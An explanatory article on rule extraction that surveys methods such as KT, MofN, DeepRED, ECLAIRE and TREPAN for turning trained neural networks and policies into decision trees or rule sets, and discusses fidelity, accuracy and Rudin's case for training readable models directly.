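# Extracting trained neural networks and policies into decision trees, rule sets and code

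## What it means to replace a network with a tree, rules or code

Rule extraction is the older name for methods that turn a trained neural network into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a short program that does the same job. The work goes back to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network so that an expert system could explain its conclusions (Zhou, *Rule Extraction*, 2004). By the early 1990s others were extracting finite-state machines (a fixed number of states, with rules for moving between them) from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Researchers have since applied the idea to networks that play games and drive cars, and lately to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

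The trained model is the *teacher*, which many papers call the oracle or the expert. The tree, rule set or program is the *student*, and *extraction* is any procedure that produces a student from a teacher.

People replace a working network with a tree, rules or code mostly because nobody can read the network. Even a modest network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters, while a tree of thirty nodes fits on a page. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, lists what people can do with a readable model: check how it reaches its decisions before trusting it with a task such as medical diagnosis, notice a pattern in the data that nobody had spotted, edit one rule without changing the others, or translate a rule into a database query. A small tree or program is also well suited to formal verification, a mathematical proof that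 some property holds for every possible input. It can take little computation to run, since a tree needs only a handful of comparisons per decision. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a tree with 1.1% as many parameters as the control network from which Dai, Chen and colleagues extracted it.

### Replacing a network or explaining it

A student can either replace the teacher or describe a teacher that stays in use. The literature has often conflated these two quite different uses.

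Suppose a bank uses a network to screen loan applications, and a tree extracted from it gives a different decision on 50 applications out of 1,000. If the bank keeps the network and gives an auditor the tree as an account of how the network decides, the account is false for those 50 applications, and the auditor can't tell from the tree alone which ones they are. If the bank replaces the network with the tree, the tree is an exact description of how all 1,000 decisions are made. But it is a different model from the network, so the bank needs to know whether it handles the 50 applications better or worse.

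Zhou made this distinction in 2004, calling the first project rule extraction "using" neural networks and the second rule extraction "for" neural networks. He was criticizing a checklist from a 1995 survey that scored extracted rules on four criteria at once: fidelity (do the rules match the network?), accuracy (are they right?), consistency (do different training sessions yield rules that classify alike?) and comprehensibility. He objected that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, a student that copies the mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy, and a student that corrects it does the opposite. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity from the checklist when the rules are meant to replace the network, and drop accuracy when they are meant to explain it. A student that outperforms its teacher is welcome as a replacement but a problem as an explanation because,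 as Bewley (2020) points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, it may hide the network's weaknesses.

Likewise, a proof that a tree never issues a certain command applies to the network only if the two give the same output on every input the proof covers.

If the network won't be used after the tree or rules are extracted, an alternative is *direct training*, which fits the tree or rules to the data or task without a teacher. Zhou says that where another technique is more accurate than the network, people should use that technique. Craven argues for training the network first because on some problems networks generalise better than directly trained trees, and a tree copied from the network can keep part of that advantage. Tasks learned by trial and error provide a further reason, since the usual training methods adjust parameters in small steps, which doesn't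 suit the hard yes-or-no branches of an ordinary tree. In the literature up to 2024 on systems that learn from reward, Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable decision-maker directly and 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque one. For decision trees alone, the counts are 10 direct and 17 fitted.

### Networks, trees, rules and policies

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input units hold the features of a case, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Each later unit multiplies every value it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps until the answers on a set of examples are mostly right. The units between input and output, called hidden units, make a network powerful. They also make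 it hard to read, because one concept may be spread over many hidden units, and one hidden unit may play a part in many concepts.

Craven gives an example small enough to take apart completely. It has no hidden units, just five inputs x1 to x5, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one output. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the constant is −9, so the network outputs "true" exactly when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

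A *rule set* is a list of if-then statements. Three rules capture this network:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then true
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then true
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then true

and in every other case the output is false. To check the second rule, put x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x5 = 0. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, already above zero, and x3 and x4 can only raise it or leave it alone. Drop the condition on x5 and the rule fails, because with x5 = 1 and x3 = 0 the sum falls to −3. There are 32 possible inputs, and network and rules both give "true" on the same eight.

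The three rules are also equivalent to a single rule that requires x1 and at least two of the three conditions x2, x3 and not-x5. A condition of the form "at least m of these n" is an *m-of-n test*. One such test can often replace a long list of rules.

A *decision tree* is a flowchart in which each internal node holds a test, each branch represents one outcome of that test, and each end point, or leaf, holds an answer. In a heart-disease tree that Craven made up for teaching, the top node tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram, a node further down checks whether cholesterol exceeds 200, and the leaves are labeled "disease" or "okay". You classify a patient by starting at the top and following the branches that match the test results until you reach a leaf.

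The examples so far treat each case separately, but many of the more interesting teachers work on tasks that unfold over time, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The *state* is the situation at one moment (where the cart is, how fast it moves, how far the pole leans), an *action* is what the controller does next (push left or push right), and a *reward* is a number the controller receives after each action, such as 1 for every moment the pole stays up. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and it can be a network, a tree or a program. *Reinforcement learning* tries out actions to find a policy that collects a lot of reward.

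### Black-box and white-box extraction

The standard classification of rule-extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which also supplied the four-part checklist. The classification sorts methods by how much of the teacher's internal structure they use.

*Black-box extraction*, which the survey calls pedagogical, uses only the teacher's outputs. The method runs the teacher on a set of inputs, records the outputs and fits a student to the pairs. For the five-input network, it can query all 32 possible inputs. But 30 true-or-false inputs have more than a billion combinations, and continuous measurements have infinitely many, so a practical method has to choose which ones to query. Black-box extraction can work on almost any teacher, whatever its internal structure.

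*White-box extraction*, called decompositional extraction in the survey, uses the weights or the activity of the hidden units, so it needs access to the network's internals. The classic version derives rules for each unit separately, then chains them together until the output depends only on the inputs. Many white-box methods work only for particular kinds of network, and several early ones treat every hidden unit as either fully on or fully off, which is only roughly true. Access to the internals can, however, make exact extraction possible. Lal and Mithal (2022) show in *NN2Rules* that their white-box method produces a rule list that gives the same prediction as the network on every input.

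The 1995 survey has a third category, eclectic, for mixtures of the two. Zhou notes that Tickle and colleagues later added a fourth, compositional, mainly for methods that turn recurrent networks into finite-state machines, since those methods use the network's internals but don't build their result unit by unit.

### Fidelity, accuracy, return and size

Write T(x) for the teacher's output on input x, S(x) for the student's and h(x) for the correct answer. Following Zhou's definitions, over a set of test inputs:

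fidelity = 1 − (share of inputs with S(x) ≠ T(x))

accuracy of S = 1 − (share of inputs with S(x) ≠ h(x))

The teacher's accuracy is the same expression with T in place of S.

A policy has no accuracy in this sense, because nobody has a list of correct actions to compare against. What counts is the *return*, the total reward of one run. If the run lasts n steps and the rewards are r1, r2, …, rn, then

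return = r1 + r2 + … + rn,

usually averaged over many runs. (Some authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward soon is worth more than the same reward late.)

*Size* is a proxy for readability and the roughest of the four measures. It is the number of nodes in a tree, the total number of conditions in a rule set, or the number of lines in a program. The three rules above have 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 conditions. The m-of-n version has four if an m-of-n test counts as n conditions, as Craven counts it. A tree with two branches at each node and a depth of d levels below the top can have up to 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, so each extra level can roughly double the number of nodes to read. Node counts can also make a tree seem easier to read than it is. In some trees a single node tests a weighted sum of all the features, and ten of those nodes are much harder to follow than ten questions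 like "is cholesterol above 200?".

### How far accuracy can drift from the teacher's

Fidelity and accuracy are different things, but for a classifier fidelity does put a limit on how much accuracy can change:

|accuracy of S − accuracy of T| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

When student and teacher give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only inputs on which they disagree can contribute to the difference in accuracy. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the teacher is right, b the share on which only the student is right, and c the share on which they give different wrong answers (possible only with three or more classes). Then the student's accuracy minus the teacher's is b − a, and 1 − fidelity is a + b + c. Since none of the three shares is negative, the absolute value of b − a is at most a + b + c, so the two accuracies differ by at most 1 − fidelity.

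In an invented example with 100 cases and two possible answers for each, the teacher gets 90 right and the student matches the teacher on 95. The student can score as low as 85, if the teacher was right on all five disagreements, or as high as 95, if the teacher was wrong on all five. If the teacher was right on three and wrong on two, the student scores 89. At a fidelity of exactly 1, which Lal and Mithal aim for, the student and teacher must have the same accuracy, so a perfect copy can't improve on its teacher.

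In practice the accuracy gap tends to be well inside the limit, because the tree's new errors are partly offset by the network errors it corrects. Craven tested TREPAN, his black-box method for growing trees, on six classification tasks. The trees disagreed with their networks on between 3.2% and 10.9% of test cases, but their accuracy was only 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points lower. On the task with the most disagreement, recognising a type of control region in bacterial DNA, the tree scored 87.4% and the network 90.6%.

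The limit is also a reason to measure fidelity when building a replacement, even if one accepts part of Zhou's case for ignoring it. Measuring fidelity requires only the teacher's answers, which take little effort to get, while the correct answers needed to measure accuracy may be expensive. If a teacher is known to be 90% accurate and a student matches it on 99% of a large set of unlabelled cases of the same kind, the student's accuracy lies between 89% and 91%.

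Two models with the same accuracy can still give different answers. If each gets 90 of the same 100 cases right and they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 cases.

### Inputs of another kind

Everything in the last few paragraphs holds for one collection of test inputs, or for new inputs drawn in the same way. Fidelity is an average over that collection, so it does not measure how well the replacement matches the network on kinds of input that the collection leaves out.

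A rule can match the five-input network on every test case and still fail badly on other inputs. Suppose x5 is false in every test case. The simple rule "x1, and either x2 or x3" then matches the network with 100% fidelity. But when x5 is true, the network requires both x2 and x3, while the rule still accepts either one. Of the 16 inputs with x5 true, the rule returns "true" on six, and the network returns "false" on four of those six. No amount of testing with x5 false would reveal these errors.

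Rare inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. If the replacement agrees with the network on 1,000 random test cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate about one such test in twenty would show no disagreements. That hardly matters for a film recommender, but it might for a controller that makes a thousand decisions an hour.

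The problem is worse for policies, because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. Small departures from the teacher can compound until the student reaches states the teacher never visited. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity on the states the teacher visits from fidelity on the states the student visits. The two numbers can differ, and neither bounds the return the way fidelity bounds accuracy. For example, a policy balancing a pole can match its teacher on 499 of 500 pushes and drop the pole because of the other one.

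There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Bewley cites Coppens and colleagues, who fitted trees to a network that played a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the size of the tree without recovering any of the lost reward. He also cites an experiment he ran with co-authors, in which decision trees copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original's actions on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

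## Reading rules from a network's weights

White-box extraction is attractive because a network's weights determine its output on every possible input, including inputs that no test set covers. In the five-input example, arithmetic on the weights was enough to show that x1 and x2 without x5 always produce "true". Early researchers tried to do the same arithmetic for every unit of a full-sized network, but soon found that there were too many combinations to check.

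### Searching through subsets of weights

For a single unit that works like the five-input network, a subset search looks for groups of inputs that switch the unit on regardless of the other inputs. It tries single inputs first, then pairs, then triples, and turns each group it finds into a rule. Fu's KT algorithm (1991) is a subset search, and Saito and Nakano used a similar search for a medical diagnosis system in 1988.

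A unit with n inputs has 2^n subsets of inputs, so each extra input doubles the search. As Craven explains, the sign of a weight shows whether an input can only help or only hinder the unit, so the search never has to consider both "x" and "not x". Saito and Nakano faced a larger search because they looked for rules that link the network's inputs directly to its outputs, bypassing the hidden units. Across the whole network, an input may help in one case and hinder in another, so it can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all. That makes 3^n candidates, or about 200 trillion for 30 inputs.

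Both methods therefore cap the number of conditions in a rule. This keeps the search manageable, but the search misses any rule that needs more conditions and can still produce many rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, note that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of 23 output units.

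### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from such searches often contained m-of-n tests written out in full. If three inputs have nearly the same weight, a rule can count how many are true instead of listing the combinations. Their method, MofN, looks directly for groups of inputs with similar weights.

The extraction method starts from a network that a program called KBANN builds from an expert's rules for the task, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. KBANN turns each concept in the rules into a unit, with large weights on the conditions that the rules mention and weights near zero on everything else. Ordinary training on examples then corrects the weights. Because the network was built from rules, its hidden units have names and its weights are already bunched around a few values.

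Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates the six steps with a unit Z, which has seven inputs and a constant of −10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, while B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

1. Group similar weights. Every weight begins as a group of its own, and the method merges the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Z ends up with a group of three and a group of four.
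2. Replace each weight with the average of its group: 6.1 for the three heavy inputs, 1.1 for the four light ones.
3. Drop any group that can't change whether the unit is on. The four light inputs add 4.4 at most. With one heavy input true, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, short of 10.9. With two heavy inputs true it is already 12.2. The light group never makes a difference, so it goes.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the constants, since the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which some units switch on. Z needs no change.
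5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is on if 6.1 × (how many of A, C and F are true) > 10.9.
6. Simplify: Z is on if at least 2 of A, C and F are true.

For most real units the arithmetic in step 3 isn't enough, so Towell and Shavlik add a cruder test. They set a group's contribution to zero on each training example and drop the group if the unit's output never changes. This shortens the rules, but they are no longer guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

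Step 6 doesn't always end so neatly either. Suppose the rule left after step 5 is

5.1 × (how many of B, C, D and E are true) + 3.5 × (how many of X, Y and Z are true) > 10.

This takes three rules: two of the first four; or one of the first four and two of the last three; or all of the last three. If a unit would need more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum instead. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, while the subset search's grows exponentially.

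### How good the rules were

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, the stretches of bacterial DNA where the reading of a gene begins, using 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA, using 1,000 sequences. The hand-written rules they started from correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples.

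On promoters, the extracted MofN rules were as accurate as the networks, within statistical error. They were significantly more accurate than rules from C4.5, a standard program for learning trees directly from data, and from EITHER, which edits the hand-written rules without a network. On splice junctions, the networks, the MofN rules and the C4.5 rules had statistically indistinguishable accuracy.

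For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own subset search, with a cap on the number of rules per unit. Its rule sets averaged 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions on splice junctions, and they were significantly less accurate than the networks on both. MofN produced nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links, but five of them are still weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

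On the training examples, the MofN rules' fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset search. Where the network was wrong, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, so most of its mistakes didn't carry over. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes overfitting, meaning whatever the network learned from accidents of its training examples. Some evidence comes from earlier promoter tests, where the rules were more accurate than the networks until they trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting. They also ran artificial problems with known correct rules, starting from deliberately damaged versions of those rules. In all but one of the settings where the network could learn the problem, the extracted rules needed fewer examples than the network to reach a perfect score.

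Craven removed the need for hand-written rules at the start by training ordinary networks with a penalty that pulls each unit's weights into clusters, then running MofN on them. On promoters, with a larger data set, the networks scored 92.1%, the extracted rules 88.9% and C4.5's rules 86.5%. On NETtalk, a task about the pronunciation of English words, the scores were 87.0%, 83.0% and 79.9%. MofN needed an average of 8.2 rules for promoters and 17.5 for NETtalk, against 23.2 and 233.5 for C4.5. However, its NETtalk rules had more conditions in total, with 662 (about 38 per rule) against 467 for C4.5.

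The penalty mattered less than one would expect. Without it, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were just as accurate but about 108 conditions longer.

### Units that are neither on nor off

KT and MofN treat every hidden unit as either on or off. In the networks they were designed for, though, a unit passes its sum through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), so its output can take any value between 0 and 1.

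Unit Z shows what can go wrong. When the light inputs are all false, Z's output is 0.999 if all three heavy inputs are true and 0.79 if only two are. A unit in the next layer might multiply Z's output by 6 and subtract 5. Its sum would be about 1 with three heavy inputs, so it would be on, and about −0.3 with two, so it would be off. The extracted rules treat both cases alike and get the second one wrong. The light inputs also matter again, because one true light input alongside two true heavy ones raises Z's output to 0.92, which is enough to turn the next unit on.

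Towell and Shavlik deal with this in step 4 by making the curve at least five times steeper before retraining the constants. Two heavy inputs then give Z an output above 0.99, so the rules fit the network again. But this network has been altered, and testing is needed to find out how much it differs from the original. Craven reports that hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values. The output layer can also be a problem when there are several classes, because the network usually picks the class with the most active output unit, even if that unit is well short of "on".

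### From one hidden layer to many

Decision trees avoid the on-or-off assumption because they can learn cut-offs, such as "h3 > 0.4" for hidden unit h3. DeepRED (2016) uses them to work backwards through a deep network. It runs the training inputs through the network, records the activity of every hidden unit, and fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if h3 > 0.4 and h7 ≤ 0.2, then class 1". For each condition in these rules, DeepRED fits another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this back to the inputs and substitutes the rules into one another.

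The substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and describing each condition in terms of the previous layer takes three rules with two conditions each. Any of the three rules for one condition can be combined with any of the three for the other, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules of four conditions. One layer further down, each of the nine becomes 3^4 = 81 rules, for a total of 729. After a third layer there are 4.8 million, before any pruning.

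In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) propose ECLAIRE, which avoids chaining rules from layer to layer. For each hidden layer separately, it fits rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activity. For each of these rules, it then labels every training input by whether the whole "if" part holds, and fits a tree that predicts this yes-or-no label from the raw inputs. The paths that end in "yes" become rules for the class that the original rule predicted. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and classifies inputs by a vote among them. If one rule from a hidden layer becomes five input rules and another becomes eight, the total is 13, however deep the network is. The running time is polynomial in the number of training examples and proportional to the number of layers.

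Both methods extract rules from the activity that the training inputs produce, and no longer from the weights, so the rules are not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of input.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the two on six tasks, using a version of DeepRED with the newer C5.0 tree learner. They also ran a black-box baseline with C5.0 rules. The table gives results for four of the tasks, averaged over five splits of the data.

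| Task | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | Black-box C5.0 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRED | 87.3% | 88.1% | 9,150 | 391 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | Black-box C5.0 | 82.8% | 85.4% | 58 | 3 |
| | DeepRED | 78.7% | 81.0% | 5,143 | 708 |
| | ECLAIRE | 84.6% | 87.4% | 396 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | Black-box C5.0 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 151 | 87 |
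| | DeepRED | 84.2% | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| Letters (26 classes) | Black-box C5.0 | 60.8% | 60.3% | 468 | 5 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1% | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

The networks themselves scored 96.6% on XOR, 86.3% on MAGIC and 95.0% on Letters. The paper reports 97.9% for MiniBooNE, which is probably a misprint, because if ECLAIRE's rules are 91.4% accurate and match the network on 94.6% of cases, the network can't be more than 96.8% accurate.

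ECLAIRE clearly outperforms DeepRED in this comparison, though it is faster partly because of the set-up: it could run on six threads, while DeepRED has to work layer by layer. DeepRED's rule counts also vary widely. On XOR, the standard deviation across the five splits was about 16,000 rules, nearly twice the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the substitution, which multiplies any small difference between two trees. On MiniBooNE, DeepRED has few rules only because most of its runs exceeded the six-hour limit until the researchers pruned it so heavily that fidelity suffered.

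ECLAIRE compares less favorably with the black-box baseline. Looking inside the network made a large difference only on XOR, where the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs is above a half, and the other eight inputs are irrelevant. No single cut separates the classes even partly, so a tree learner that picks one cut at a time has no basis for choosing the first. ECLAIRE still produced 87 rules for XOR, where four would be enough. On MAGIC, MiniBooNE and two breast-cancer tasks, its fidelity was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's, but it produced roughly two to ten times as many rules.

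On Letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline and worse than C5.0 rules trained directly on the data, which scored 63.1%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few training inputs satisfy each hidden-layer rule for C5.0 to learn to describe that rule well. When they let ECLAIRE treat the raw inputs as an extra layer, its accuracy rose to 64.9%, with 1,842 rules.

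## TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

A black-box method can go beyond the training inputs by generating its own and querying the network for their labels, which gives it as many labelled examples as it needs. Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around such queries in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), and Craven developed it further in his thesis the same year.

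### How the tree grows

TREPAN grows a tree from the top down, much like C4.5 and the older program CART. Those programs put all the training examples at the top node, choose the test that best separates the classes, send the examples down the branches and repeat the process at each new node. TREPAN works as follows:

1. Relabel the training examples. The network classifies each one, and its answer replaces the recorded one, even when the network is wrong.
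2. Fill up the node. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach it, generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the top, and label them with the network.
3. Choose the yes-or-no test on a single feature that best separates the labels.
4. Try to improve that test by extending it to an m-of-n test.
5. Create a new node for each outcome. If nearly all the inputs that reach it have the same label, make it a leaf.
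6. Move to the unfinished node that offers the most fidelity to gain, and go back to step 2. Stop when the tree reaches its size limit.

TREPAN scores a test by its gain ratio, as C4.5 does. Suppose 1,000 inputs reach a node and the network labels half of them "disease". The entropy of the labels, which measures how mixed they are, is −0.5·log₂0.5 − 0.5·log₂0.5 = 1 bit. A test sends 500 inputs each way, with 400 "disease" labels on one side and 100 on the other. Each side has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The gain ratio divides this by the entropy of the split itself, which is 1 bit for an even split, so the ratio is also 0.28. The division penalises tests with many outcomes. TREPAN's tests always have two, and in his thesis Craven uses the plain gain instead.

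The search for an m-of-n test adds one condition at a time, and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. For the five-input network from the first section, the top node could test x1. Below it, the search could start from "x2", move to "at least 2 of x2 and x3", and then reach "at least 2 of x2, x3 and not-x5". The x1 test and this final test together reproduce the network exactly. TREPAN doesn't let a feature appear in more than one m-of-n test on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be a hard logical problem.

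C4.5 and CART finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node N with the highest value of

reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the share of all inputs that arrive at N and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.02. A node that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03 and comes first. Because the tree grows in this order, a user can stop it at any size and still have a reasonable approximation of the network.

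A node becomes a leaf when a statistical test shows, with high confidence, that almost all inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik set both the confidence level and the required share of inputs at 95%. Craven's formula for the number of inputs needed, if they all have the same label, is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions allowed and z depends on the confidence level. With z = 1.645 and ε = 0.05, the test needs 52 inputs.

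### Why generated inputs help, and when they don't

Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree gets deeper. The heart-disease data in the 1996 experiments cover 303 patients, about 273 of whom are available for training. After four even splits, about 17 patients remain at each node. With 13 features and many possible cut-offs, some test will separate 17 patients well by chance. TREPAN adds 983 generated patients before choosing a test. The network labels these patients, so they add no information about heart disease beyond what the network has learned, but they show much more precisely where the network's decision boundaries lie.

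To generate inputs, TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature in the training data, using counts for categorical features and a smoothed curve for numeric ones, and draws new values from it. When Craven drew values uniformly instead, fidelity was considerably lower on three of his six tasks, because TREPAN refined parts of the tree that real cases seldom reach.

TREPAN draws each feature independently, so it loses the correlations between them. Suppose two features are always equal, and each is true half the time. Half of the generated inputs will then have one feature true and the other false, a combination that never occurs. Training gave the network no reason to prefer one answer over another for such inputs, but it still returns one, and TREPAN may use up nodes copying those answers. The thesis version tries to recover some of the correlations by re-estimating each feature's distribution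 from the training examples that reach each node. In Craven's tests, this made almost no difference.

Craven also ran TREPAN without generated inputs. On heart disease and promoters, the trees' fidelity often fell as they grew, and on the NETtalk pronunciation task it was consistently lower than with generated inputs. Generated inputs made little difference on the voting task or on the protein-coding task, which already has 20,000 examples. TREPAN did considerably better without them at diagnosing faults in telephone lines. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies among the telephone features, which made the generated inputs misleading. He suggests using a model that represents the dependencies, or using real unlabelled cases when many are available, as they are for DNA.

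### Results on four tasks

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from the data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise promoters (468 DNA sequences) and protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples), and predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes, with one vote left out to make the task harder. TREPAN could use at most 15 internal nodes. The last column gives the number of conditions in all the tests, with an m-of-n test counting as n.

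| Task | Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Network | 84.5% | | | |
| | C4.5 | 71.0% | | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| | ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | | 15.7 | 48.8 |
| | TREPAN | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | Network | 90.6% | | | |
| | C4.5 | 84.4% | | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| | ID2-of-3 | 83.5% | | 12.6 | 47.5 |
| | TREPAN | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
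| Protein coding | Network | 94.1% | | | |
| | C4.5 | 90.3% | | 155.0 | 155.0 |
| | ID2-of-3 | 90.9% | | 66.0 | 455.3 |
| | TREPAN | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | Network | 92.2% | | | |
| | C4.5 | 89.2% | | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| | ID2-of-3 | 87.8% | | 19.2 | 77.3 |
| | TREPAN | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The extracted trees are 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks and 1.1 to 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5's trees. Their advantage over both kinds of directly trained tree is statistically significant except on promoters. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree is also far smaller.

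The heart results show how fidelity limits the difference in accuracy between the tree and the network. The two disagree on 5.9% of patients, so the tree's accuracy must be within 5.9 points of the network's 84.5%, between 78.6% and 90.4%. Because there are only two classes, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. The actual gap is 2.7 points, so the network alone is right on 4.3% of patients and the tree alone on 1.6%, or roughly 13 and 5 of the 303. Even the lower limit of 78.6% is well above C4.5's 71.0%, so the fidelity figure is enough to guarantee that the extracted tree is more accurate than C4.5's on this task, but not on the other three.

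Craven later applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and a tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network in about 90% of states. They disagreed mostly in states where the network predicted nearly the same cost for stopping and continuing. Craven did not measure how long passengers would wait with the tree in control. The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. It was right on 61.6% of the 216 test days, TREPAN's tree on 60.6% and C4.5's on 52.8%, but with so few days none of the differences was significant at the 5% level.

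### Does the detour through a network pay?

For these results, Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks did better than trees, because he reasoned that extraction makes little sense on other tasks. The results therefore don't show how often a network is worth training first.

Some of TREPAN's accuracy gains are also smaller than they first appear. When Craven reran the heart task for his thesis, with larger samples and a higher size limit, C4.5 scored 74.6% and TREPAN 83.2%, which reduced TREPAN's advantage from 10.8 points to 8.6. On promoters, TREPAN's trees were 2.4 points more accurate than C4.5's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and TREPAN's trees averaged 105.5 conditions while C4.5's averaged 7.0. On NETtalk, an improved ID2-of-3 significantly outperformed TREPAN, scoring 85.3% to TREPAN's 83.9%, although its trees had 137 internal nodes and TREPAN's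 had 26. Craven attributes TREPAN's lower score largely to its size limit.

Another reason to doubt the comparison is that C4.5 is *greedy*. It picks the best-looking test at each node and never reconsiders it, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a less promising test, as the XOR task showed. A poor result for C4.5 therefore doesn't prove that every small tree trained on the same data would do badly.

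### Rudin's case for direct training

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should train a readable model from the start when decisions seriously affect someone's life. Much of her argument concerns explanations of a model that stays in use. One of her objections is that nobody can tell which of the explanations are wrong. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a rule based on race could imitate the model fairly well without describing how it works.

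These objections no longer apply if the tree replaces the network, but Rudin's claim about accuracy still does. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She says that on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler classifiers. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the results and correcting the data made a larger difference.

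She also objects to comparing a 1984 tree program with a 2018 neural network and then blaming readability for the gap. She says greedy programs might use 200 conditions where five would do. When such a program does badly, it is hard to tell whether no small tree can do the task or the program just failed to find one that can.

Her main example is a rule list that the CORELS program produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and experts designed it by hand, so the example doesn't show that a rule list can match a neural network. She also cites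 more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

Rudin's general argument for expecting readable models to exist is based on what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a given data set is close to the best. Many quite different models often fit limited data about equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a reason for optimism rather than a guarantee. For images, where deep networks have a large advantage, she proposes a readable network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures.

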